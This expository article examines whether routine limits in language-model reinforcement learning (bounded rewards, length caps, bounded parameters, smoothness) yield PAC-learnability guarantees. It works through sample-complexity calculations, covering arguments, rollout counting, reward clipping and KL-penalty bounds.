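# Whether bounded rewards, length limits and bounded parameters make reinforcement learning of language models provably learnable

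## What a learnability guarantee for language-model training says

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate example answers. Developers train the model on a finite list of prompts, but users of the released model will type different ones. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies inference from finite data, can be used to work out when good results on the training prompts imply good results on new ones. A learnability guarantee is a theorem that gives conditions under which this holds, the number of samples required and the margin of error.

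The dispute is over the conditions for such a guarantee. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, prove a learnability theorem for language models, assuming a reward in a fixed range, a cap on response length, bounded parameters and a smoothness condition. They regard all four as routine in current training. If they are right, most training runs already have a guarantee. Its value depends on exactly what the theorem establishes and in what units.

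### The training loop

Each step begins with a prompt, such as a maths problem, drawn from the list. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random using probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different responses, and the model acts as a rule that assigns a probability to each one. Researchers call this rule a policy, written π, and a single response sampled from it a rollout.

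The training software collects several rollouts per prompt, obtains a reward for each and updates the parameters. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the update depends on how each rollout's reward compares with those of the others for the same prompt. Suppose 5 of 16 rollouts reach the right answer and receive a reward of 1, while the other 11 receive 0. The average is about 0.31, so each correct rollout counts as +0.69 and each wrong one as −0.31. The update makes responses like the correct ones more likely and responses like the wrong ones less likely. The process then repeats with new prompts and a slightly different policy.

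The reward can come from human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with a record from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on model answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that if one response scores higher than another by Δ, annotators prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ). A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 100 to every score would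 fit the comparisons equally well, so the data do not determine the zero point of the scale.

A verifiable reward comes from a check that a computer can run. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained models on maths problems where algebra software compares the final answer with the known one, programming tasks where the code must pass unit tests, and database questions where the query must return the right result. When accuracy is measured, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

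With either kind of reward, the quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward

J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with the prompt x drawn from a distribution D and the response y from π(·|x).

Many runs also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the reference model (the model before reinforcement learning).

The example throughout is a run that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt, at most 8,192 tokens per response, and a verifiable reward of 0 or 1. One pass through the prompts produces 160,000 rollouts and up to 1.3 billion tokens. Because the reward is 0 or 1, J(π) is the share of fresh problems that the model gets right on the first try.

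### Probably, approximately

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the standard form of guarantee, called PAC for "probably approximately correct", in 1984 for classification. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the version for reinforcement learning: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of optimal after a stated number of episodes. The guarantee is "probable" because it allows a failure probability δ, and "approximate" because it allows an error ε. The failure probability can't be zero because a random draw of training prompts may be very unrepresentative, and the error can't be zero because even an ordinary draw misses some detail of the distribution.

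For language models, Su and Wu start from a class Π, the set of all policies that the model can express as its parameters range over their permitted values. They take the policy in the class with the highest average reward on the training samples, the empirical maximiser, written π̂. The class is PAC-learnable if for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1 there is a finite number N(ε, δ) such that, with N samples or more,

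Pr[ J(π̂) ≥ sup J(π) − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the supremum runs over all policies in Π. The function N is the sample complexity. In the usual definition the same N must work for every prompt distribution, which matters in practice because nobody can write down the distribution of maths problems.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05 in the example run. If the best policy the 7-billion-parameter model can express solves 80% of fresh problems, then the empirical maximiser solves at least 75%, with probability at least 95% over the draw of training prompts.

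The guarantee is relative to the best policy in the class. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, call this kind of learning agnostic because it doesn't assume that the class contains a good policy. If the best policy in the class solves 30% of fresh problems, one that solves 25% satisfies the guarantee. Fresh problems are new prompts from the same distribution D, not whatever users ask a year later. The definition also concerns the empirical maximiser π̂, whereas an actual run performs some number of gradient updates and stops. Su and Wu deliberately leave the optimisation method out of their analysis so that the result holds for any algorithm, but this means the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular algorithm finds π̂.

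### What counts as a sample

N is the number of samples, and in this literature a sample can be a prompt, a rollout or a preference label. Steier counts episodes and Jia and colleagues count trajectories, both of which amount to rollouts for a language model. Su and Wu use more than one unit. Their definition averages the reward over prompt–response pairs, and their appendix equates sample complexity with the number of rollouts or queries. But their proof averages over prompts, using the policy's expected reward on each one, which is the average reward over infinitely many sampled responses.

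The example run has 10,000 prompts and 160,000 rollouts, so counting rollouts instead of prompts overstates the sample size by a factor of 16. Suppose a policy always solves algebra problems and always fails geometry problems, and half of all problems are of each type. Its 16 rollouts on any one prompt all earn the same reward, so the last 15 add no information about J(π). The standard error of the measured success rate is 0.5/√10,000, or half a percentage point. Treating the 160,000 rollouts as independent samples would give an eighth of a percentage point.

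Real policies are less extreme, but the structure is the same. Zhu and colleagues split the error of a measured reward into two parts. The error from seeing only some of the prompts shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, and the error from sampling only some of the responses shrinks with the square root of the total number of rollouts. Anyone can sample more responses after training, but the list of prompts is fixed, so the prompt error eventually dominates the total. From here on, n therefore means the number of prompts unless the text names another unit.

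A preference label is evidence of what annotators like, so it affects the policy only through the reward model. Once the reward model is fixed, a developer can use it to score millions of new rollouts without learning anything more about the annotators. A guarantee about the number of prompts needed therefore does not establish whether there were enough labels to train the reward model. The example run needs no labels because its reward is verifiable.

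### From one policy to a whole class

The mathematics starts with a single policy, chosen before anyone looks at the prompts. For each of n independently drawn prompts, take the average reward of its rollouts, which is a number between 0 and 1. Let Ĵ(π) be the mean of these n numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance that this mean misleads:

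Pr( |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| > t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a gap of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.0136 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If a policy solves 62% of the 10,000 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is therefore 60.6% to 63.4%. The gap does not depend on the number of parameters or the length of the responses, but it is proportional to the range of the reward. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, it would be ten times as wide.

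Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained policy. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains that the learner has used the data to pick its model, so the model's scores on those data are no longer independent draws. Suppose 1,000 policies each solve exactly half of all problems and are tested on 100 prompts, with results independent across policies. For one policy fixed in advance, the inequality allows a gap of 13.6 points. But the luckiest of the thousand will typically score around 66%, so training by choosing the top scorer produces a policy that looks about 16 points better than it is.

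The remedy is to control all the policies at once. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Apply it to the events "policy π has a misleading average", one for each member of a finite class with |Π| members, and the chance that any of them misleads by more than t is at most 2|Π|·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ again gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every policy in the class,

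|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √( (ln|Π| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

This property, called uniform convergence, means that the average reward on the training prompts is close to the true average for every policy in the class at once. For the 1,000 policies and 100 prompts above, the permitted gap is 23 points, enough to account for the lucky 66%. With 10,000 prompts it falls to 2.3 points. The method is useful because the gap depends on the number of policies only through a logarithm. Enlarging the class from a thousand policies to a million raises the gap at 10,000 prompts only from 2.3 points to 3.0.

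PAC-learnability follows directly. Call the gap g and the best policy in the class π\*. Then J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − g, because the average for π̂ is off by at most g. Also, Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π\*), because π̂ has the highest average, and Ĵ(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − g, because the average for π\* is also off by at most g. Together these give J(π̂) ≥ J(π\*) − 2g, so π̂ is within ε of the best policy when g is ε/2. For that, n = 2(ln|Π| + ln(2/δ))/ε² prompts are enough. With 1,000 policies, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, n is 8,478, a little under the example run's 10,000.

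Uniform convergence is also useful when a run stops short of the maximiser. The final policy is then not guaranteed to be near the best in the class, but as long as it belongs to the class, its average reward on the training prompts is within g of its true average, however the optimiser reached it.

A neural network with real-valued parameters can express infinitely many policies, so ln|Π| is infinite. But policies with nearly the same parameters usually earn nearly the same reward, so a finite set of them can approximate the rest. The covering number of a class of functions at distance r is the size of the smallest set of functions such that every function in the class is within r of one in the set. Here the functions are f_π(x), the expected reward of policy π on prompt x, and the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values on any prompt.

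Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and answers by method A with probability θ and by method B otherwise. θ can take infinitely many values, but changing it by 0.01 changes the expected reward on any prompt by at most 0.01, so the fifty values 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99 cover the whole class to within 0.01. With n = 10,000, the union bound over these fifty policies limits the gap between measured and true average reward to 1.9 points. Rounding any other θ to the nearest of the fifty values changes each average by at most one point, so every policy in the class has a gap of at most 3.9 points. Using 500 values, with every θ within 0.001 of one of them, reduces this limit to 2.4 points, because the rounding error drops tenfold and the union bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm.

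A grid with fifty settings for each of d parameters has 50^d points. The natural logarithm of that is about 3.9·d, so the complexity of the class grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a bound for language models with the same trade-off. The bound has a complexity term d·ln(8B/ε), where B limits the size of the parameters and ε is the grid distance, and a rounding term proportional to ε. The proof sets ε to about d·ln(n)/n to balance the two.

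### Finite and affordable

The definition of PAC-learnability requires N to be finite but sets no limit on its size, and finiteness alone is easy to meet. Sutherland points out that every class of models in practical use is finite, since a computer stores each model in a bounded number of bits. A 100-megabyte network occupies 800 million bits, so there are at most 2^800,000,000 such networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 555 million. By the union bound, any policy class stored in a bounded number of bits is therefore PAC-learnable in this sense if the reward or loss is bounded, even without weight decay, a length limit or any other regularisation.

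For a class of 100-megabyte networks, Sutherland calculates that it takes about 28 billion examples to come within 0.2 of the best network with a probability of only one half. The example run's model is 140 times as large, filling 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. With 10,000 prompts, the same formula bounds the gap for 100-megabyte networks at about 166. This bound is called vacuous because it is true but gives no information, since a reward between 0 and 1 already limits the gap to 1.

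Counting every storable network separately makes the bound looser than necessary. Sutherland notes that the union bound treats the errors of two networks as unrelated even when the networks differ by only 0.00001 in a single parameter. Covering numbers tighten the bound by grouping similar networks together. Only a calculation, not a proof that N is finite, can show whether they tighten it enough for a model with billions of parameters.

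A training run can also have enough prompts but far too few rollouts. The union bound needs a number of prompts that grows with ln|Π|, and the same prompts can be used for every policy in the class. Rollouts are harder to share, because a policy's average reward is taken over its own responses. The most direct method, which Jia and colleagues describe, is to run each policy for about 1/ε² rollouts and keep the best. With an error of 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about 400,000 rollouts for 1,000 policies and 400 million for a million policies. Cleverer methods reuse one policy's rollouts to evaluate another. But Jia and colleagues also cite a lower bound from earlier work showing that, for some policy classes, any method needs a number of rollouts that grows either with |Π| itself or exponentially with the number of steps in a rollout.

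"Learnable" can mean that some finite number of samples is enough, or that a number someone could actually collect is enough. Whether a finite number is enough is a property of the class, but someone training a model wants to know whether they can collect that many samples.

For real-valued parameters, even the finite version needs an argument based on the tools above. Hoeffding's inequality requires a reward with a fixed range. The cover requires parameters that stay inside a bounded region, because a finite grid cannot cover an unbounded one, and a limit on how fast the expected reward can change as the parameters move. Response length affects this rate because a slight shift in each token's probabilities has 8,192 chances to alter a response of 8,192 tokens. Developers cap rewards, lengths and parameters for other reasons, mostly stability and cost. Which of these limits provide the finite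 complexity that the guarantee needs, and how large is N under them?

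## The proof that routine training limits are enough

According to Su and Wu, ordinary training practice already provides the finite complexity that the guarantee needs. They start from four assumptions:

1. Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
2. The model has d trainable parameters, and the vector θ that holds them stays within a distance B of the origin.
3. Moving the parameters by a distance r changes the next-token probabilities, after any text, by at most L_step·r in total (the sum of the absolute changes over the vocabulary).
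4. No response is longer than T tokens.

They conclude that the class of policies is PAC-learnable under these assumptions. The theorem is strong because it adds few other restrictions. The reward can come from a reward model or a unit test, and it can jump from 0 to 1 when a single character changes. The prompts can follow any distribution, as long as they are drawn independently. Vocabulary size doesn't appear in the bound.

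Su and Wu say their assumptions reflect "routine constraints in contemporary LLM training pipelines rather than idealized simplifications", and they give a reason for each. Length is limited because every training run has a hard cap on tokens. Developers usually normalise or clip rewards to a fixed interval, commonly 0 to 1, partly to keep the optimisation stable. Weight decay restrains the parameters by shrinking them slightly at each update. The KL penalty and low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network, also restrain them. The smoothness assumption is realistic because neural networks are Lipschitz under standard conditions, and Su and Wu argue that gradient clipping, which caps the gradient used in each update, limits the sensitivity further.

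Not every theorist sees the limit on the parameters as routine. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) prove a related bound for systems with continuous states, such as robots, and call the assumption of bounded parameters "artificial". But whether real training bounds the parameters is a separate question from whether the proof works when they are bounded.

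### How far a change in parameters can move the reward

Imagine two policies, with parameters θ and θ′, answering the same prompt side by side. While their texts agree, their next-token probabilities differ by at most L_step·‖θ − θ′‖ in total. Some tokens gain half of that total and others lose the other half, so one can link the two random draws in such a way that the policies pick different tokens with a probability of at most L_step·‖θ − θ′‖/2. With at most T tokens, the chance that the responses differ anywhere is at most T times as large. Su and Wu drop the factor of one half, which only loosens the bound, and write L_seq = T·L_step. (Their own version uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses.)

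Identical responses earn identical rewards, and the rewards of different responses are at most 1 apart. The expected rewards on a prompt x therefore satisfy

|f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)| ≤ L_seq·‖θ − θ′‖.

With ten-token responses and L_step = 1, moving the parameters by 0.001 changes the expected reward on any prompt by at most one percentage point.

Because the reward is bounded, the proof doesn't have to track how two responses diverge. Changing one token near the start can change everything after it, but the difference in reward can't exceed 1. In Wang and colleagues' setting, states are vectors and rewards depend smoothly on the state, so their proof has to track how a small discrepancy grows from step to step. If the discrepancy can double at every step, the corresponding multiplier after ten steps is 2,036, compared with 10 in Su and Wu's proof.

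### From smoothness to a number of prompts

The rest of the proof applies the covering argument to a ball in d dimensions, aiming for uniform convergence with a gap of at most ε. Su and Wu choose a finite set of policies that covers the class at distance ε/4. By the inequality above, two policies are that close whenever their parameter vectors lie within ε/(4·L_seq) of each other. Every vector in a ball of radius B can be put within r of one of (3B/r)^d points, by a standard result. Setting r = ε/(4·L_seq) shows that the finite set needs at most (12·L_seq·B/ε)^d policies.

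For each of these, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap above ε/2 to 2·exp(−nε²/2), and the union bound multiplies this by the number of policies in the set. If none of them has a gap above ε/2, then no policy in the whole class has a gap above ε, because swapping a policy for its nearest neighbour in the set changes the training average by at most ε/4 and the true average by at most another ε/4. Setting the failure probability to δ and solving for n gives

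n ≥ (2/ε²)·( d·ln(c·L_seq·B/ε) + ln(2/δ) ).

Su and Wu leave the constant c unspecified, and the covering result used here makes it 12.

The length limit, the smoothness constant and the radius B must be finite, but their exact size matters little because they appear inside the logarithm. The reward range matters more, because the proof uses it both to turn a difference in probabilities into a difference in rewards and to apply Hoeffding's inequality. With rewards from 0 to 10, the same absolute error would take 100 times as many prompts. The number of parameters has the most direct effect because it multiplies the logarithm.

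The first row below gives the number of prompts for a toy model with two parameters, ten-token responses, L_step = 1 and B = 1, when the gap should be at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Each later row changes one quantity.

| Change to the toy case | Prompts needed (approx.) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,600 |
| Failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 | 4,500 |
| Length limit T from 10 to 1,000 | 5,400 |
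| Radius B from 1 to 1,000 | 6,300 |
| Parameters d from 2 to 4 | 6,400 |
| Gap ε from 0.1 to 0.05 | 15,400 |

Making the ball a thousand times wider adds about 2,800 prompts, roughly the cost of two more parameters.

The d in the formula has to be the number of trainable parameters, because the covering step uses that number. A rank-8 adapter on a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 trainable parameters, so d is 65,536. It is easy to use 8 by mistake, because Su and Wu describe d as the effective dimension of the trainable part of the model and give the rank of a low-rank adapter as an example.

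### An average that ignores the policy

The derivation so far concerns f_θ(x), the exact expected reward of a policy on a prompt. But the main text of Su and Wu's paper defines the training average as the mean of R(x_i, y_i) over n prompt–response pairs, which may be "rollouts or logged data". If the pairs come from a log, this mean is the same for every policy. For example, if 6,200 of 10,000 logged responses are correct, the average is 0.62 whatever θ is. Every policy in the class is then an empirical maximiser, including one that always answers wrongly. Su and Wu's definition of PAC-learnability requires any empirical maximiser to be near-optimal. On this reading, a class that contains both a good policy and a bad one could never be learnable.

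Wang and colleagues point out that changing the predictor in supervised learning changes the loss on a fixed set of examples, while changing the policy in reinforcement learning changes the distribution of samples that a fixed reward function scores. An average over logged rewards fixes both the samples and the reward function, so it doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

In the appendix, Su and Wu repeat the logged formula and then use the same symbol for another average, (1/n)·Σ f_θ(x_i). This average does depend on θ, and their proof is sound for it. But the theorem assumes that f_θ(x) is known, so it doesn't count the rollouts needed to estimate it. The example run must estimate f_θ(x) from 16 rollouts. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, that estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

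For a single policy this hardly matters, because the errors mostly cancel over 10,000 prompts. But each policy needs its own rollouts, and in the toy case the finite set contains up to 1.44 million policies. Hoeffding's inequality would still apply with one rollout per prompt for each policy, because any one policy's 3,600 rewards are independent numbers between 0 and 1. So the number of prompts wouldn't change, but the number of rollouts would be about 5 billion.

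### How earlier theorists reused rollouts

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) faced the same problem for general sequential decisions in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, and their theorem accounts for the sampling. They wanted to test many policies on the same data. An ordinary rollout doesn't allow this, because a second policy may soon choose a different action, and the rest of the rollout then can't be used to evaluate it.

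They solve this with a trajectory tree. Using a simulator, they try both actions from the starting state, then both from each resulting state, and so on for H steps. Any policy traces a path through the tree, so a single tree can test every policy. The number of trees needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies for a finite class, and with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension for an infinite one. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every possible combination of choices.

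The method also applies to language models. Once a token is chosen, adding it to the text involves no randomness, so the tree for a prompt is the set of all possible responses with their rewards. Kearns and colleagues score a randomised policy on a tree by its expected return over all paths, which for a language model is f_θ(x). Each of the n samples in Su and Wu's theorem therefore corresponds to a complete tree.

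Kearns and colleagues also report that, with two actions, building m trees takes about 2^H·m calls to the simulator. If the toy model had a vocabulary of two tokens, each prompt would have 1,024 possible ten-token responses, and 3,600 prompts would require about 3.7 million rewards, far fewer than 5 billion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though, there are 2.5 billion possible responses of just two tokens, so nobody could build the tree.

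They also have a method for recorded data, provided the recorded actions were random. To evaluate a policy, they keep only the trajectories in which every action matches what the policy would have done, then take an average. With two actions and ten steps, about 1 trajectory in 1,024 matches a given deterministic policy. For 1,000 policies, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, their formula gives a sample size of 8.7 million trajectories. This average does depend on the policy, because different policies match different trajectories.

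Steier finds that, throughout the literature on recorded data, the number of samples needed includes a factor for how well the data cover the target policy's behaviour. If the data contain none of that behaviour, no number of samples is enough without further assumptions. Su and Wu's formula has no such factor, so it can't be a guarantee for arbitrary recorded data.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

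*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) replaces the tree with a list of random numbers, drawn before the search begins and reused for every policy. A starting state and its random numbers form a scenario. Once the scenario is fixed, the policy determines everything that happens.

For a language model, a scenario would be a prompt plus one random number between 0 and 1 for each token position. If the policy gives token A a probability of 0.60 and token B a probability of 0.40, a random number below 0.60 selects A and a higher one selects B. Every policy can be run on the same scenarios, using one rollout per scenario, so a search that tries 1,000 parameter settings on 3,600 scenarios needs 3.6 million rollouts. Ordinary training software draws fresh random numbers at every step instead of reusing them.

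Ng and Jordan prove that the number of scenarios needs to grow only polynomially with the horizon. Their experiments suggest that a few can be enough when the policies are simple. In a simulator where a rider steers a bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, they trained policies with thirty weights on just 30 scenarios of up to 500 steps. Over ten training runs, the median riding distance to the goal was between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres. Earlier researchers had reported about 7 kilometres with another method.

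Handling the sampling explicitly loses the smoothness that Su and Wu rely on. Suppose the random number is 0.55 and a small update lowers the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.54. The chosen token switches from A to B, and the reward for that scenario may jump from 1 to 0. The expected reward changes only a little, because few random numbers fall between 0.54 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues point out that their own smoothness theorem fails for discrete states because of such jumps. Su and Wu work with f_θ(x), which averages over all the random numbers. This gives them a smooth function but removes the rollouts from the count.

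Ng and Jordan also show that fixed random numbers can be badly misleading. In their example, every action leads to a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy is worth 0. But the simulator gives each of infinitely many actions its own set of random numbers that lead to −1, and each set covers half of the interval from 0 to 1. However many random numbers someone draws, some action's losing set contains none of them, so that action scores +1 on every draw. This happens even though the policies are very simple, each always taking the same action. The complexity limit therefore has to apply to the policies and the sampling procedure together.

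Ng and Jordan note that uniform convergence also holds without any Lipschitz condition if the policy has a small number of real parameters and the policy, simulator and reward each take a bounded number of arithmetic operations. Su and Wu's assumptions are therefore sufficient for a finite N but not necessary, and a run that violates one of them may still be provably learnable by another argument.

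### The trained policy and the best policy

Su and Wu's proof of the theorem ends with the uniform gap. They take the further step to near-optimality, which doubles the error, only in a later proof about several models working together. Kearns and colleagues, like Ng and Jordan, include the factor of two and state their result as a policy within 2ε of the best. So in the toy case, 3,600 prompts put the empirical maximiser within 0.2 of the best policy, while getting within 0.1 takes the 15,400 prompts in the last row of the table.

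The extra step also requires training to find the empirical maximiser, or something close to it. Let κ be the difference between the highest training average in the class and the one that the run achieved. With a uniform gap of g, the trained policy satisfies

J(π) ≥ sup J − 2g − κ.

Suppose a run ends with a policy that solves 70% of its training prompts, and g is 0.1. The policy then solves at least 60% of fresh prompts. If the best parameter setting would solve 95% of the training prompts, κ is 0.25, and the trained policy could be up to 45 points worse than the best one. The developer can't measure κ because they don't know the highest training average.

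The lower limit of 60% doesn't depend on κ, so it holds even if the search stops at a local maximum, as Kearns and colleagues note. The missing count of rollouts also matters little here, because only the final policy needs measuring. In the example run, 16 new rollouts on each of the 10,000 training prompts would measure that policy's training average to within 0.34 percentage points with 95% confidence. Showing that the policy is near-optimal, by contrast, involves comparing it with every policy in the class, including policies whose best responses the run has never sampled.

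A developer who only wants to know how well the trained policy performs on fresh prompts can more simply test it on prompts kept out of training. The policy doesn't depend on those prompts, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, with no cover or union bound. With 1,000 such prompts and one rollout on each, the measured success rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't involve B, L_step or T, and it uses only one of Su and Wu's four assumptions, the bounded reward.

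## Checking that the reward is bounded

Su and Wu's theorem and the simple held-out test both assume that the reward lies in a fixed range, which makes sample averages reliable. Suppose a scoring procedure gives 1,000,000 to one response in 100,000 and 0 to the rest, so the true average is 10. A developer who samples one response on each of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of measuring an average of exactly 0. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but its bound on the gap between the measured and true averages is about 13,600 for a range of 1,000,000, compared with 0.0136 for a range of 1.

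Bounding the reward does not limit how many policies the class contains. Suppose the class has a policy for every possible way of answering every prompt. One of these policies solves the 10,000 training problems and fails all others. Its reward is always 0 or 1, but its average reward is 1 in training and its true average is close to 0 if the supply of problems is large. Su and Wu's proof therefore handles the reward range and the size of the policy class in separate steps, as does the proof in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Zhu and colleagues use verifiable rewards, which are automatically bounded, and still have to compress the parameter update into very few numbers to get a tight result.

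A fixed range isn't necessary either. Steier describes work that replaces it with conditions on the reward's moments, such as its variance. The resulting bounds loosen gradually as the variance grows. But a developer would then have to justify a variance limit for every policy in the class, which is hard for a reward model's scores.

### Checks and reward models

The example run's reward is always 0 or 1, so it meets the condition. Adding a 0.1 bonus for correct formatting would widen the range only to 1.1.

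Some other automatic scores are unbounded. *LongR* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents, using a contextual reward that can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. One variant clips the reward at −1, which gives it a range of 2. The score is a ratio, however, so it is still undefined when the denominator is zero. Clipping raised the overall result on the LongBench v2 test from 36.23% to 36.98%, so the bound did not reduce performance here.

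Reward models don't naturally produce bounded rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that the standard design adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal features into a single number. Nothing in that layer keeps the number between 0 and 1.

Even these scores are technically bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. But nobody knows that maximum, and the required sample size depends on it. To get a usable range, a developer has to clip the scores at both ends or pass them through a function with known upper and lower limits, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−r). Capping r only from above, say at 5, leaves the reward with no known lower limit.

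### Normalising by the batch

Developers often standardise scores (whitening) by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The resulting scale changes whenever the mean or standard deviation changes. If the running mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 1, a score of 10 becomes +2. If the mean rises to 12 and the standard deviation to 2 later in training, the same score becomes −1.

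The original version of GRPO standardises rewards within each group of rollouts on the same prompt. In a group of 16, each correct rollout receives +1.48 when 5 are correct, and +3.87 when only 1 is correct. The second value is the largest possible for a group of 16, because no number in a group of G can lie more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the group's mean. Group normalisation therefore bounds the training signal, even if the raw rewards are unbounded.

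The guarantee has to refer to the raw score, with normalisation treated as part of the optimiser. The normalised score is not a reward in the theorem's sense, because it depends on the other 15 rollouts as well as on the prompt and response. It also averages 0 over every group, so a policy that solves 90% of problems gets the same average as one that solves 10%. The example run still qualifies because its raw reward is 0 or 1, but normalising unbounded raw scores would not make a run qualify.

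### The KL term inside the reward

To subtract the KL penalty from a rollout's reward, the software computes the log-ratio

ℓ = ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x),

where π_ref is the reference model, and uses r − βℓ as the reward. Averaged over the policy's responses, ℓ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. For a single response it has no fixed range, because the reference model may give that response an extremely small probability. It also accumulates over tokens. If the policy makes every token of an 8,192-token response 1% more probable than the reference model does, ℓ is about 82. With β = 0.01 the penalty is then 0.8, nearly as much as a correct answer earns.

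Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse the common remedy, which is to clip ℓ so that it stays between −τ and τ. If r is between 0 and 1, then r minus the clipped penalty lies between −βτ and 1 + βτ, an interval of length 1 + 2βτ. They apply Hoeffding's inequality once to the n prompts and once to the K rollouts on each prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average of the clipped objective is then within

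(1 + 2βτ) · ( √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK)) )

of its true value. For the example run with β = 0.01, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 1.2, the prompt term is 0.0148 and the rollout term is 0.0037. The result is about 0.022, compared with 0.0185 for the 0-or-1 reward alone.

This figure applies to one policy fixed before anyone draws the prompts. If a developer tests 20 saved checkpoints on 10,000 new prompts and keeps the best, a second theorem in the same paper adds ln 20 under the square roots, along with a slightly larger constant, which raises the bound to about 0.030.

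Clipping also biases the average. Tang and colleagues show that the clipped and exact objectives differ by at most β times the average amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ. Suppose 5% of responses have a log-ratio of 30 and the rest stay below 10. With β = 0.01, clipping at τ = 10 then shifts the objective by 0.01 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.01. Using a hundred times as many prompts would cut the sampling error from 0.022 to 0.0022 but leave this bias at 0.01.

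The best threshold τ balances the two errors. If α is the sum of the two square roots (0.0185 in the example), raising τ by a small amount h adds 2βαh to the sampling bound and removes about βh times the share of clipped responses from the bias. The two changes cancel when the share of clipped responses is 2α, which is 3.7% in the example, whatever β is. Tang and colleagues suggest setting τ to clip about this share of rollouts. They call this a heuristic if the same rollouts are used to choose τ and evaluate the policy, because their theorem treats τ as fixed. Choosing τ on a separate batch would solve the problem.

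By this rule, τ = 10 could be much too low for long responses. Clipping a log-ratio of 82 to 10 removes 72 units, which changes that response's contribution by 0.72.

A developer interested only in the share of problems solved can leave the KL term out of the guarantee, since Su and Wu's J contains only the reward. But if the run maximises r − βℓ, even a perfect optimiser could miss the empirical maximiser, the policy with the highest average r. The guarantee would then cover only the uniform gap.

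### Why the range can matter exponentially

In the bounds so far, doubling the reward range doubles the error. The dependence can be much worse when a developer has to learn the reward from human comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the win probability p = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) for a reward gap of Δ has the slope

p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + e^Δ + e^−Δ),

which shrinks roughly like e^−Δ for large Δ. Where the curve is nearly flat, very different reward gaps produce almost the same win rate. At Δ = 10, annotators choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons. A thousand labels would almost certainly be unanimous, as they would be at Δ = 15.

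With m labels on one pair, the win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). Dividing this by the slope gives the standard error for Δ, which leads to the approximate label counts below.

| Reward gap Δ | Better response wins | Slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 in Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 509 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,214 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,042 |
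| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

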